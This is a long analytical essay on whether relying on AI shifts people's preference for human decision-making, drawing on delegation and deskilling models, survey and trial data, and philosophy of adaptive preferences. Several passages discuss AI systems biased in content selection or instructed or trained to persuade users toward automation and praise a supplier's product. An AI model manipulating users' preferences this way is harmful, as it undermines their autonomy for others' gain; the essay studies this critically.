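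Pagan, Barrie and colleagues (2026), in *Polarization by Default*, found that AI models that select content have leanings. They had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google choose the ten best of 100 real social media posts, and repeated this 540,000 times. When the posts came from Twitter (now X), the models chose left-leaning authors disproportionately often, even though right-leaning authors were the largest group. This bias mostly remained when the instructions were changed. The experiment did not involve readers or articles about automation, so it supports only the first step of the argument.

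People pick up some things from AI. In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) cite research showing that words typical of chatbots have spread into academic writing and even into speech on podcasts. Future models will learn from those texts and recordings. Removing AI-written text from the training data wouldn't break this feedback loop, because AI has already influenced how people themselves write and speak. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno also warn that models contain values that users didn't choose and may mistake for neutral information.

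Human advisers disagree with one another, so their influences partly cancel out. If hundreds of millions of people consult a few similar systems, a leaning those systems share could push all of those people the same way. This is the strongest reason to think AI could shift the attitudes of a whole population, which a persuasive friend can't do. But the spread of vocabulary is very different from the spread of a norm about who should decide, and no data yet connect the two. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) still lists AI's effect on the formation of norms among the questions for future research.

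### The nearest thing to a direct measurement

No published experiment appears to have measured whether AI changes what people would give up to have a human decide. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno say there is almost no research on a related question, how repeated delegation affects people's capacity to think for themselves.

The closest result comes from *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, which measured whether people want a human to confide in. In its longest experiment, run with OpenAI, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice. Before and after, participants said whether they would choose an AI, and whether they would choose a human, for talking about personal issues:

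| Daily topic | Would choose an AI | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Free choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

A month of non-personal conversations changed almost nothing, so familiarity with a chatbot was not enough to produce the effect. Random assignment makes it likely that the personal conversations caused the difference, although more than half of those who enrolled dropped out or failed to meet the study's requirements. The effect could also spread beyond people who seek AI out. In the two shorter experiments, 70.1% chose an AI after confiding in one, compared with 45.5% after confiding in a human stranger, and this shift appeared even among people who had at first asked for a human.

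Belief updating may explain much of this. Five minutes with the AI greatly improved people's opinion of the support it could give. Afterward, those who had asked for a human but got the AI rated its support as highly as people who had wanted an AI had rated it beforehand. People may also confide in an AI without wanting it to make decisions. Someone who tells a chatbot about her divorce, for example, may still insist on a human judge.

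A more direct experiment could use the imagined clinic again. Patients would discuss their care with a chatbot for six months. Researchers would randomly assign them an ordinary chatbot, one instructed to defend human decisions, or one instructed to defend automated decisions. A comparison group would get the same facts about the AI's performance on a printed sheet. Everyone would state which AI error rates they would accept and how many errors they expect before the six months, immediately afterwards and a year later.

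If the premium fell among users of the ordinary chatbot but not among readers of the sheet, and both groups expected the same number of errors, everyday conversation with AI would be weakening the preference itself. If the premium changed only among patients whose chatbot was instructed to persuade, the danger would come mainly from whoever writes the instructions. Researchers could test the training route by adding two versions of one assistant, one trained on ratings of single answers and the other on ratings over several months.

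The last measurement would need the most participants. In the 2026 persuasion experiments, the AI's effect shrank to 15% of its original size, and detecting an effect that much smaller takes about 45 times as many people. An experiment large enough to detect the initial effect could easily miss what remains of it a year later.

### What pushes the other way

AI's spread also provokes opposition, as the growing anger among young Americans suggests. People who notice a chatbot promoting automation may react against it. *Tailored to you* found a possible sign of this on the first day, when people took less of the advice from chatbots told to personalise it, but the gap narrowed over the week. Telling people that a message comes from AI hasn't made it less persuasive in experiments so far, according to Hackenburg and colleagues.

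Opponents of automation can use persuasive AI too. A union could use a chatbot to argue for human judges as fluently as a software company uses one to argue against them. The outcome would then depend on which side reaches more people and on AI developers, who could decide which positions their models can be used to argue for.

Some developers say they want to protect human control. In "An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI" (October 2026), OpenAI names human agency as one of five values that should guide its models. Another, which it calls the foundation, is faithfulness to human intent, and it treats a person's instructions as the usual evidence of what she values. These two values can conflict. By the second month Maria wants the assistant to decide, so an assistant that follows her instructions will decide for her, even if its behaviour in the first month is the reason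 she asks.

A developer's stated aims also don't show how its model behaves, and a company that earns money when people use its model has a reason to welcome growing reliance. Still, the group results in *Tailored to you* suggest that developers can influence how far AI displaces people. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* proposes that a chatbot should encourage users to contact other people when a conversation turns emotional, but the 28-day experiment did not test whether such reminders work.

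## Modelling control preferences as changing instead of fixed

People's control premium partly determines how often they delegate, and how often they delegate may in turn change their premium. Where the two will settle is hard to predict by intuition, so a formal model helps. Economists call a preference *endogenous* if it changes within the model, and *exogenous* if the model takes it as given. The nearest existing model of delegation to AI makes skill endogenous, but not the preference for control.

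### A model of skill and reliance

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, describe a person who faces many similar tasks, does some herself and hands the rest to an AI. Her skill, *h*, runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect performance. The share of tasks she delegates is *p*, and the AI's skill is *c*. In slightly simplified notation, the two equations are:

change in *h* = *h*(1 − *h*) × [(1 − *p*)(1 − *h*) − *D* × *p* × *h*]

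change in *p* = *k* × *p*(1 − *p*) × [(1 − *h*)² − (1 − *c*)²]

In the first equation, her skill rises with practice on the tasks she does herself and decays with the tasks she delegates, with *D* setting the strength of the decay. The second equation compares her loss with the AI's, where loss is the squared distance from perfect performance. If her skill is 0.4 and the AI's is 0.5, their losses are 0.36 and 0.25, so she delegates more. If her skill is 0.6, her loss is 0.16, so she delegates less. *k* sets how fast she adjusts, and the factors in front of the square brackets keep both quantities between 0 and 1.

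If a person always delegated the same share of her tasks, her skill would settle at the same level wherever it started. With a decay strength of 2 and a third of her tasks delegated, that level is 0.5. But if the share she delegates depends on performance, there are two stable outcomes: she does everything herself and reaches perfect skill, or she delegates everything and has no skill left.

A *saddle*, a point of balance that a small push can upset, lies between the two. With an AI skill of 0.5 and a decay strength of 2, it occurs where a person's skill is also 0.5 and she delegates one third of her tasks. A curve through this point separates the starting positions that lead to each outcome. Suppose two people each have a skill of 0.5, but one delegates 30% of her tasks and the other 36%. The first gains slightly more skill from practice than she loses, so she overtakes the AI and stops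 using it. The second slowly loses skill, falls behind the AI and delegates still more.

A better AI makes the second outcome more likely. If the AI's skill is 0.8, the saddle moves to a skill of 0.8 and delegation of 11%. Someone with a skill of 0.8 who delegates 15% of her tasks keeps her skill if the AI's is 0.5, but loses it if the AI's is 0.8. Huang and Vishnoi also prove that for anyone who starts out less skilled than the AI, using it improves performance at first, but after some point makes it worse than it would have been without the AI.

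That last result assumes that practice eventually makes a person perfect, and so better than the AI. If AI beats even the best-trained humans at a task, people could still lose their skill by delegating, but their results would not suffer as long as the AI was available. The all-or-nothing outcomes are also a simplification. In one extension of the model, people learn from studying the AI's answers and keep some skill even when they delegate everything, though there are still two separate outcomes.

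### Evidence that people lose skill

Short experiments suggest that people learn less when AI does the work. Liu (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematics and reading. AI improved their results while they had it, but afterwards they performed worse without it and were more likely to give up. In the logic puzzles of *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for AI help also did worse once it was gone. How much of the reasoning they had done themselves mattered more than how often they had asked for help, and simply counting delegated tasks would miss this difference. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that experiments like these do not establish a lasting loss of skill.

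The evidence from working professionals conflicts. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who performed colonoscopies (bowel examinations). In the three months before their clinics introduced AI that points out growths, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without the AI. But *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists several published objections. For example, the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and two other measures of detection did not fall significantly.

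A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before the AI period and 27.2% after it. That difference could easily be chance, but the trial can't rule out a fall to about 23%, which would be nearly as big a loss as the Polish one. Neither study tests full delegation, because doctors using this kind of AI still do the examination and get some practice.

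### Lock-in without a change of taste

Huang and Vishnoi model one person at a time. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, considers what happens when many people each decide whether to check an AI's work. Hila describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person gains from a choice that leaves the whole group worse off.

Suppose unchecked AI work is worth 10 to the first analyst in a firm who relies on it. Once everyone relies on it, errors have spread and it is worth only 6 to each analyst, plus 2 for working the same way as colleagues. Careful checking is worth 9 to each analyst if they all do it, but only 7 to the last one who still does, because she can't keep up with the others. The first analyst to stop checking gains 1 (10 instead of 9), and so does the last (8 instead of 7). They all end up with 8 instead of the 9 they would have had if everyone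 had kept checking.

Hila calls this result *delegation lock-in*. The numbers are invented but follow Hila's formula, in which the value of relying on AI is the quality of the result divided by the effort it takes, plus a gain from doing what others do. Quality eventually falls as more people rely on AI, partly because they lose the ability to judge its output.

Hila considers outcomes other than lock-in plausible. A minority of people who care most about reliability or understanding may go on checking, especially if their colleagues expect it. Employers and regulators could also require people to disclose their use of AI and document where their claims come from, which would change what each person gains by skipping checks. All of this is theory, and Hila does not estimate how likely each outcome is.

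### What both models leave out

In Huang and Vishnoi's equations, people delegate more when AI performs better than they do and less when it performs worse. The users in Hila's model want efficiency, reliability, understanding, new ideas or a mixture of these. Neither model includes people who value human control for its own sake, though some people seem to. In *Choose Your Agent*, for example, only 19% of users preferred the AI that negotiated for them, even though it produced the largest gains.

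Han and colleagues describe a similar result from a game in which a group had to reach a shared target or risk losing money. Groups succeeded more often when members delegated their moves to software agents, yet most participants said afterwards that they would rather play themselves. This may be partly because the gains were very unequal.

To add a fixed control premium to Huang and Vishnoi's model, suppose a person delegates more only if the AI's loss is at least 0.11 smaller than hers. If the AI's skill is 0.5, its loss is 0.25, so she delegates more only while her own loss is above 0.36, or equivalently while her skill is below 0.4. The premium moves the saddle from a skill of 0.5 and delegation of 33% to a skill of 0.4 and delegation of 43%. Someone with a skill of 0.5 can now delegate 40% of her tasks without sliding into dependence, so her preference for human control also protects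 her skill.

This premium has exactly the same effect in the equations as a mistaken belief that the AI's skill is 0.4, so researchers can't distinguish the two using data on delegation alone. If the premium shrinks as people delegate more, it protects them least when they rely on AI most. To include this, the model would need a third equation for how tastes change.

### How economists model changing tastes

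Bowles (1998), in *Endogenous Preferences*, reviews how markets and other institutions might change what people want. He defines preferences broadly, as the reasons for a person's behaviour other than her beliefs and abilities, so they include values and habits as well as tastes. A new institution can change what people do without changing their preferences, by changing their options. Under Bowles's test, a preference has changed if the new preference also explains what people do in other situations. If a bank replaces its loan officers with software, its customers will use the software because they have to. If they later choose software over a human at a different bank that offers both, their preference may have changed.

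Bowles describes several ways in which preferences can change. People can come to like something through mere exposure, as in Zajonc's experiments. They can also carry what they learn from one kind of task into the rest of their lives. He cites an experiment in which less than four hours of group tasks changed people's views on apparently unrelated subjects. People may also adjust their values to fit what they already do, as when a worker becomes a foreman and adopts the opinions of other foremen. A judge who must follow a program's recommendations might come to believe in them for the same reason. Bowles concedes that little of the evidence would convince a determined sceptic.

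Economists often represent such changes with a model of *habit formation*, in which past behaviour builds up a habit that affects present choices. Suppose a person's habit moves a fifth of the way each year towards the share of decisions she currently delegates. If she switches from delegating nothing to delegating everything, her habit is at 20% after one year, 36% after two and about 49% after three. If her premium falls as the habit grows, it keeps falling for years after the switch. It would rise again if humans went back to making the decisions, unless the habit is permanent in the model.

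Bowles models *conformist transmission*, in which a view spreads simply because it is common. Suppose that people who want human decisions lose 0.1 units of benefit, and that conformity gives their view an advantage of 0.4 times the amount by which the share of people who hold it exceeds one half. The loss and the advantage cancel out when 75% of people hold the view. Above that share, the view spreads to everyone despite the loss, and below it, the view dies out. A preference for human control could therefore look secure for decades and then collapse after a small drop in support.

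### Why a minority taste can survive

The generational change that surveys look for depends on how children acquire their tastes. In *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences*, Bisin and Verdier (2001) model two sources of taste, parents and society. Each parent has one child and passes on her own taste with some probability. If she fails, the child copies the taste of a random person from the population.

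Suppose 20% of parents want humans to decide, and they pass this preference on with probability 0.4. Of their children, 40% get the preference directly from their parents. The other 60% copy someone at random, and a fifth of those copy a person who wants humans to decide, which adds 12%. So 52% of these children want humans to decide. The other parents pass on their own preference with probability 0.1, and 18% of their children (a fifth of the remaining 90%) end up wanting humans to decide. In the new generation, 24.8% want humans to decide.

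Bisin and Verdier's equation gives the same result. If *q* is the share of people who want human decisions, and *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the probabilities that the two kinds of parents pass on their tastes directly, then

change in *q* = *q*(1 − *q*)(*d*₁ − *d*₂).

Here that is 0.2 × 0.8 × (0.4 − 0.1) = 0.048, or 4.8 points per generation.

If the two probabilities never changed, the taste with the higher one would eventually replace the other. But Bisin and Verdier assume that parents choose how much effort to put into passing on their taste. Parents with a common taste make less effort, because their children will probably pick it up from other people anyway. Parents in a minority can't rely on this, so they try harder as their taste becomes rarer, which keeps it from disappearing.

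Bisin and Verdier (2023), in *Advances in the Economic Theory of Cultural Transmission*, give a formula for the long-run share of people with a given taste, when there are two possible tastes. The share equals how much parents with that taste would mind their child having the other one, divided by the sum of that amount and the equivalent amount for the other parents. If both kinds of parents mind equally, the population ends up evenly split. If parents who want humans to decide mind only a quarter as much as the others do, 20% of people will want humans to decide in the long run.

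The result depends on parents judging their children's choices by the parents' own tastes, which the economists call *imperfect empathy*. In another article, Bisin and Verdier (2001) show that if parents judged by the child's tastes instead, the whole population would come to share one taste. The model also treats a taste as something a person either has or lacks, whereas a control premium can have any size. If children averaged their parents' premium with society's, everyone would end up with the same premium. More elaborate models of this kind can preserve differences.

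*The Economics of Cultural Transmission and Socialization*, by Bisin and Verdier, points out that much of the interest in these models comes from the survival of ethnic and religious traits across generations. Parents may care much less about who decides a loan application than about their children's religion. Gallup's survey of young Americans found that many parents talk to their children about relying too much on AI, but parents can do that without teaching their children to want a human judge.

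People's tastes also change after childhood. *Economics of cultural change* (2025) models people who learn tastes from their parents as children and may later switch under the influence of peers. The model has three possible long-run outcomes: everyone converges on one taste, people with different tastes mix, or they live apart.

Children could also copy AI. In the example above, where each side minds equally, suppose a chatbot that always favours automation replaced one in ten of the people a child might copy, and parents adjusted their efforts accordingly. An even split between the two tastes would then shift to about 41% in favour of human decisions and 59% against. A slight but constant influence from AI would shrink the group that wants human decisions, but not eliminate it.

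### An illustration with invented numbers

These ideas fit into a much simpler model of the control premium, which illustrates how much difference an endogenous preference can make. None of its numbers are estimates.

Suppose people can get the same legal advice from a human or an AI. Let *g* be the AI's advantage, measured by how much cheaper it is, as a fraction of the human's price. A person chooses the AI if *g* is greater than her premium. Premiums differ from person to person and spread evenly from *w* below the average, *m*, to *w* above it. The share of people who delegate is then

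*s* = (*g* − *m* + *w*) / (2*w*),

but never less than 0 or more than 1. The average premium may in turn depend on how many people delegate:

*m* = *M*(1 − *a* × *s*).

*M* is the average premium when nobody delegates. The number *a* describes how tastes respond to delegation once people have had time to adjust. If *a* is 0, tastes are fixed. If *a* is positive, people want a human less as delegation spreads, because they habituate or copy one another. If *a* is negative, they value human decisions more as these become scarce.

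Suppose *M* is 0.30, *w* is 0.20 and *g* is 0.20. With fixed tastes, premiums range from 0.10 to 0.50, and a quarter of people have one below 0.20 and choose the AI. If *a* is 0.5, this first quarter lowers the average premium to about 0.26, which brings the share who delegate to 34%. That lowers the premium again, and the process settles at 40%. A premium that rises with scarcity works in the opposite direction:

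| How tastes respond | *a* | Share who delegate | Average premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tastes | 0 | 25% | 0.30 |
| Habituation | 0.5 | 40% | 0.24 |
| Premium rises with scarcity | −0.5 | 18% | 0.33 |

How tastes respond also changes the effect of any later improvement in AI. If *g* rises from 0.20 to 0.24, the share who delegate rises by 10 percentage points with fixed tastes, by 16 with habituation and by about 7 if the premium rises with scarcity. A forecast that assumed fixed tastes could therefore be too low or too high.

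#### When the same people can end up in two different states

Besides speeding up delegation, habituation can make both an all-human and an all-AI state stable. Suppose people are much more alike, so that *w* is only 0.05, and *a* is again 0.5. If nobody delegates, the average premium is 0.30 and the lowest is 0.25, so nobody wants the AI as long as its advantage is below 0.25. If everyone delegates, the average premium is 0.15 and the highest is 0.20, so everyone keeps using the AI as long as its advantage is above 0.20. If *g* is between 0.20 and 0.25, the same people, with the same technology at the same price, could therefore remain in either state.

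Which one they live in depends on their history. Suppose *g* is 0.22, everyone uses a human, and a shortage of lawyers then forces some people to use the AI for several years. If the shortage affects half of them, the average premium falls to 0.225. When the lawyers return, only 45% of people still want the AI, and that share shrinks to zero as tastes recover. If the shortage affects 70% of people, the average premium falls to 0.195 and 75% want the AI afterwards, a share that grows until everyone uses it. The tipping point between these two outcomes is a shortage that affects 60% of people.

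A tipping point like this exists only if tastes respond strongly and people are alike. More precisely, *a* × *M* must be greater than 2*w*. When *w* was 0.20, *a* would have had to be above 1.33. In a varied population, some people switch early and others hold out, so delegation changes gradually. With fixed tastes, or a premium that rises with scarcity, there is never more than one stable state.

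Huang and Vishnoi also found two stable outcomes, but for a different reason. The users in their model become dependent because they lose skill, and they would do better if they regained it. In the illustration, nobody loses skill, and people in the all-AI state no longer want a human enough to pay for one. Training would therefore help the users in Huang and Vishnoi's model but would not change anything in the illustration.

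### When drift makes little difference

Whether a changing premium matters in practice depends on how fast AI improves in the meantime. Suppose *g* starts at 0.10 and grows by 10% a year. It passes a fixed premium of 0.30 after 11.5 years. If the premium shrinks by 3% a year, *g* passes it after 8.7 years, so drift brings the switch forward by less than three years. Other rates of improvement give very different results:

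| Yearly growth in AI's advantage | Premium shrinks 3% a year | Premium fixed | Premium grows 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 18.3 years | 37.2 years | never |
| 10% | 8.7 years | 11.5 years | 16.7 years |
| 50% | 2.5 years | 2.7 years | 2.9 years |

If AI's advantage grows by half every year, changes in people's taste for control hardly affect when they will hand over a decision, and AI's performance and price are more useful to study. If the advantage grows slowly, gradual changes in taste can halve the time until people switch, or prevent the switch altogether.

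Drift matters most when AI's advantage, *g*, has a ceiling. For example, an AI can't be much more accurate than a human who rarely errs. Suppose *g* can never exceed 0.20. With a fixed premium of 0.30, the average person would never delegate, but a premium that shrank by 3% a year would fall to 0.20 after about 13 years. From then on, the average person would delegate to an AI at the ceiling, even though it had stopped improving.

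A rate of 3% a year is only a guess. It would halve the premium in about 23 years, roughly the pace of the slow changes researchers found after German reunification and in new democracies. Opinion on Stockholm's road charge changed much faster. None of these cases involved a premium for human decisions, so they give only a rough idea of the range of possible rates.

### Reasons to keep preferences fixed

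Most economists have assumed fixed preferences, which Bowles acknowledges greatly simplifies their work. A model with fixed tastes has fewer unknowns, so a few observations can show it is wrong. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that economists should treat tastes as stable and look for the causes of changed behaviour in prices, incomes and accumulated experience. On this view, a person who uses AI more after a year may have learned how to get better answers from it, so that AI's advantage has grown for her while her premium has stayed the same.

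A model in which the premium can change can explain any result. Suppose researchers find that the share of people who delegate in the illustration has risen from 25% to 40%, but they have not measured AI's advantage. The new share fits habituation (*a* = 0.5) if AI's advantage is still 0.20, fixed tastes if the advantage has grown to 0.26, and a premium that rises with scarcity (*a* = −0.5) if the advantage has grown to 0.32. A researcher who chooses *a* after seeing the data therefore learns nothing about tastes from the fit.

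It therefore makes sense to assume fixed preferences until measurements require otherwise. Bowles's test helps here, because a real change of taste should also appear in situations that the researchers did not use to estimate it. For instance, patients who have become used to AI at their clinic might also pay a smaller premium for a human at the pharmacy, though they might not if the premium is specific to each kind of decision, as some of the survey evidence suggests.

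But assuming that preferences are fixed can also lead to mistakes. A planner who assumes this will expect a temporary shortage of human experts to have only temporary effects on demand. In the example with the lawyers, that expectation would be right if the shortage affected half the population but badly wrong if it affected 70%.

### What data would measure the response of tastes

Even the sign of *a* is unknown. Members of the American panel became less willing to delegate over ten months, while more of them used AI. This might suggest that *a* is negative, but the survey could not separate tastes from opinions of AI's performance.

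Comparing places with more and less delegation would not settle the question either, because a lower premium can itself cause more delegation. Suppose tastes are fixed, and the average premium is 0.25 in one town and 0.35 in another. With *g* and *w* both at 0.20, 37.5% of people delegate in the first town and 12.5% in the second. A researcher who assumed that delegation had caused the difference in premiums would calculate that *a* is 1, when it is 0.

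Researchers therefore have to vary delegation themselves, or find places where it changed for reasons unrelated to people's tastes. The imagined trial with the clinic's X-rays would do the first. If exposure to the AI lowered the average premium from 4 points to 2 while beliefs about errors stayed the same, *a* would be 0.5.

That trial would measure only the effect of a patient's own experience. To include conformity and scarcity, researchers would have to vary how common AI is around her. They could randomly assign whole towns to have AI read 20%, 50% or 80% of X-rays, while letting patients state which error rates would make them prefer a doctor. If the premium is 4 points without any AI and *a* is 0.5, the average premiums in the three groups should be 3.6, 3.0 and 2.4 points. Using three levels would also show whether the response follows a straight line, as the illustration assumes,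 or gets steeper beyond some point.

The measurements would have to continue for years to show how fast tastes change, and they should include a period after the AI is withdrawn. Pedersen and colleagues compared doctors' results before, during and after they used AI to see whether they learned from it or lost skill. The same design would show whether a premium that fell while AI was in use recovers afterwards. If it returned to 4 points once doctors read every X-ray again, people would have adapted to their circumstances. If it stayed at 2, the change would be lasting, and a model in which the premium depends only on how much is currently delegated would be wrong.

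Researchers could collect most of the other data they need at the same time. Huang and Vishnoi explain how to estimate their model from records of which tasks people delegate, occasional tests without AI, and the AI's results on the same tasks. If researchers also asked people at what price or error rate they would switch, and how well they expect the AI to perform, they could estimate skill, beliefs and taste together. Hospitals and public offices that introduce AI in stages could ask both questions at each site before and after the change. This would be much cheaper than an experiment with whole towns, but it would work only if the order of the sites did not depend on how keen people already were.

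## When a changed preference is a loss and when it is learning

Suppose a town's last magistrates retire and the council can't find anyone to replace them, so it buys an AI to hear minor criminal cases. Most adults object because they think only a person should judge another person. But cases that took ten weeks now take two days, and human judges overturn 4% of the AI's decisions on appeal, compared with 7% of the magistrates'. Thirty years later, the council asks residents whether it should hire magistrates again. Few see any reason to, and those who grew up with the AI are the least likely to.

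The town's residents might be content because they learned that the AI is a better judge, or because they stopped wanting something they could no longer have. Either way, the arrangement has turned out well if the aim is to give people what they want. But a town with a worse AI might have come to approve of it just as much. People's approval of an arrangement is weak evidence that it is good when the arrangement helped to produce the preferences they judge it by.

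### Sour grapes

In La Fontaine's fable, a starving fox sees ripe grapes high on a trellis, can't reach them, and declares that they are unripe. The social theorist Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), uses the term *adaptive preference formation* for this kind of adjustment of people's wants to what they can get. He uses the idea against utilitarianism that judges choices by how well they satisfy people's wants. On that view, the fox loses nothing if someone keeps the grapes from him, since he thinks they are unripe. Elster objects that the fox thinks so only because he was sure he couldn't have them, so his indifference can't justify keeping the grapes from him.

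Elster objects to how adaptive preferences form. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that he describes an unconscious reaction to the discomfort of wanting what one cannot have, and makes no claim about what is objectively good for a person. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum are more concerned with the result. People who have had little all their lives may ask for little and call themselves satisfied, so their reports understate how badly off they are. According to *Sen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance*, a paper about young people who rejected higher education, Sen and Nussbaum therefore consider what people have reason to value as well as what they do value.

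These arguments apply to different residents of the town. A woman who was 40 when the magistrates left, and who stopped wanting them back because there was no hope of their return, is like Elster's fox. Her grandson never wanted a magistrate, so he had no painful wish to suppress. Sen and Nussbaum's argument could still apply to him, but only if he has reason to value a human hearing, as he does schooling, and he and his grandmother's generation disagreed about that.

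### The charge of paternalism

If contentment can be a symptom of deprivation, anyone who dislikes another person's choice can dismiss it as adaptation. Nussbaum acknowledges that her list of things everyone should be able to do includes some that many women don't want for themselves. She replies that governments should guarantee the opportunity and leave people free not to use it. In the town, this would mean offering every defendant a human magistrate without making anyone choose one.

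The philosopher Serene Khader argues that public institutions should try to change preferences that oppression has distorted, according to a review of her book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*. Officials would start from an idea of what a flourishing life needs but, as a safeguard, would work out what to do by deliberating with the people concerned.

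Other philosophers defend adaptation. Breakey notes in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* that few would disregard adapted preferences altogether, and La Fontaine ends his fable by asking whether the fox did better to dismiss the grapes than to complain. *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many such preferences are fully rational, and that the person's own appraisal of a preference shows whether it is worth having. A resident's preference would pass this test if she could say that she once wanted a magistrate, couldn't have one, and is glad she stopped minding. Accepting her appraisal is more respectful than overruling her, but the circumstances that changed her preference may also have shaped her appraisal of it.

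The objection that people come to prefer whatever they are used to also applies to the older generation. The adults who wanted human magistrates grew up when all magistrates were human, so their preference matched what was available as closely as their grandchildren's does. Even if the grandchildren merely got used to the AI, it would not follow that their grandparents were right.

### Judging by the old preferences, the new ones or both

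In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2018) asks which values a person should use to make a decision that may change them. In one of his examples, Aneri can join the police or become a conservation officer. Police work would frustrate her as she is now because it leaves little room for self-direction. But people's values tend to adapt to their jobs, and as a police officer she would probably come to care more about conformity. The job would then suit her slightly better than conservation work suits her now.

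Judging only by the new values is too lenient. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularised *nudges*, ways of presenting a choice that steer people without removing any option. They proposed that a nudge is legitimate if people would judge themselves better off afterwards, given time to reflect and all the relevant facts. Pettigrew discusses a problem with this test in *Nudging for changing selves* (2022). Suppose a government nudges a man who would rather stay childless into adopting. He comes to love the child, so he approves of the nudge. In a 2021 post of the same title on the blog Open for Debate, Pettigrew says the man might approve even if the government had used subliminal messages or emotional blackmail.

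Asking people both before and after would rule this out, but it fails in other cases. In another of Pettigrew's examples, someone values life as a parent at 128 and life without children at 120. If she adopts, these values will fall to 12 and 8. She prefers parenthood at both times, yet adopting leaves her with a life she hardly values. Similarly, the town's residents might prefer the AI both before and after the switch but come to think much less of their court. A survey that asked only which arrangement they preferred would not detect that change.

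Pettigrew proposes treating a person as a group of past, present and future selves and averaging how much they value each outcome. The present self may count for more, but the others must have some weight unless their values are morally abhorrent. If the would-be parent gives her present self three-quarters of the weight, adopting scores 99 and staying childless scores 120, so she should not adopt.

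The same method can be applied to a resident who values the human court at 10 and the AI court at 6. After living with the AI, she would value it at 9. With the same weights, the AI court scores

¾ × 6 + ¼ × 9 = 6.75,

which is less than the 10 she would go on getting from the human court. Her later contentment is therefore not enough to justify the switch. But if she were to become an enthusiast who valued the AI court at more than 22, its score would exceed 10. This is a weakness of the method, because a skilled manipulator would aim to produce exactly that kind of enthusiasm. It also can't help with her grandson, who has no earlier self to consult. For him, the town would have to weigh one generation's values against another's.

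Carroll and colleagues propose a stricter rule, *unambiguous desirability*. An AI system may act in a certain way only if the person would rate the result at least as highly as having no system, under every set of preferences they could come to have. The town's AI fails because the adults objected at the start. But doing nothing always passes, and is sometimes the only option that does. If the town later applied the same kind of rule to a plan to bring back magistrates, the young would object and the AI would stay, so the rule used this way protects whichever arrangement is already in place.

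We can't tell from numbers alone whether a changed preference is a loss or learning. Carroll and colleagues show that the same mathematical example can describe sinister or welcome influence, depending on the story that goes with it. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) likewise argues that developers need to know why people's moral judgements changed before deciding whether an AI should follow the new ones.

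### Four tests for an acceptable change

A changed preference looks most like learning when it comes from accurate experience. The older residents who changed their minds pass this test because they have seen both kinds of court and can compare them. The young pass only half of it, since they know the AI well but have only heard about magistrates.

But experience can't justify every change. In *Preference Change*, Strohmaier and Messerli recognise fundamental changes in what people want, as well as changes that come from updated beliefs. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that after a fundamental change, the new preferences are no better informed than the old. A resident who no longer cares whether her judge can feel mercy hasn't discovered a fact, so the appeal figures can't show whether she was right to stop caring.

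Another test is whether people would endorse how their preference came about. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) cites an argument by the philosopher Ben Colburn that hidden influences undermine autonomy, because people then can't correctly understand why they want what they want. The town could tell residents everything that may have shaped their views, including what their schools taught and what chatbots advised, then ask them again. The change would pass the test if residents still supported the AI.

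This test, too, can be circular. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose that an AI system should act only in ways the person would still endorse given the preferences she ends up with. The man nudged into adopting would endorse what happened to him, so this condition is not enough alone. Kanwal and Tran combine it with other limits, including one on how far a system may shift someone's preferences. Asking for consent in advance doesn't solve the grandson's case, because nobody can consent to their own upbringing.

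The town should also find out whether anyone gained by causing the change. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) describes manipulation as an outsider deliberately changing someone's preferences without their permission, even if they know about it. The AI's supplier earned fees and the council saved on salaries, but that alone proves little, since a piano teacher also earns money from pupils who come to love music. It would be more serious if the supplier had paid for school lessons on the failings of human judges, or trained the town's chatbots to praise its product. If people stopped wanting magistrates only because there were none, nobody manipulated them, but they may have lost just as much as if someone had.

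The last test is whether the change can be reversed. Elster used reversibility to tell learning from sour grapes. Someone who has learned that one option is better should keep her view when the other becomes available again, whereas someone who has merely adapted may switch back. The town could hire two human magistrates for a few years and assign defendants to them or the AI by lottery. If residents still preferred the AI after seeing both, sour grapes would be a poor explanation. If their support for the AI collapsed, they had probably been making the best of what they had. The experiment would also give the young the experience they lack, so it is the most useful test to run first, though it is possible only while someone still knows how to do a magistrate's job.

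A change can be good without being reversible, as becoming a parent often is. Reversibility protects against mistakes, but it costs money if the town has to keep training magistrates whom hardly anyone wants. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. A town that kept its human court forever, just to protect the preferences of 30 years ago, would be preventing a legitimate change.

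### If nobody minds losing control

Even if the change passed all these tests, some people would still call it a loss if it spread from one town's court to governments and economies everywhere. Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity would lose an enormous amount of potential if it could no longer direct economic resources towards ends it chose, even if people lived no worse than today.

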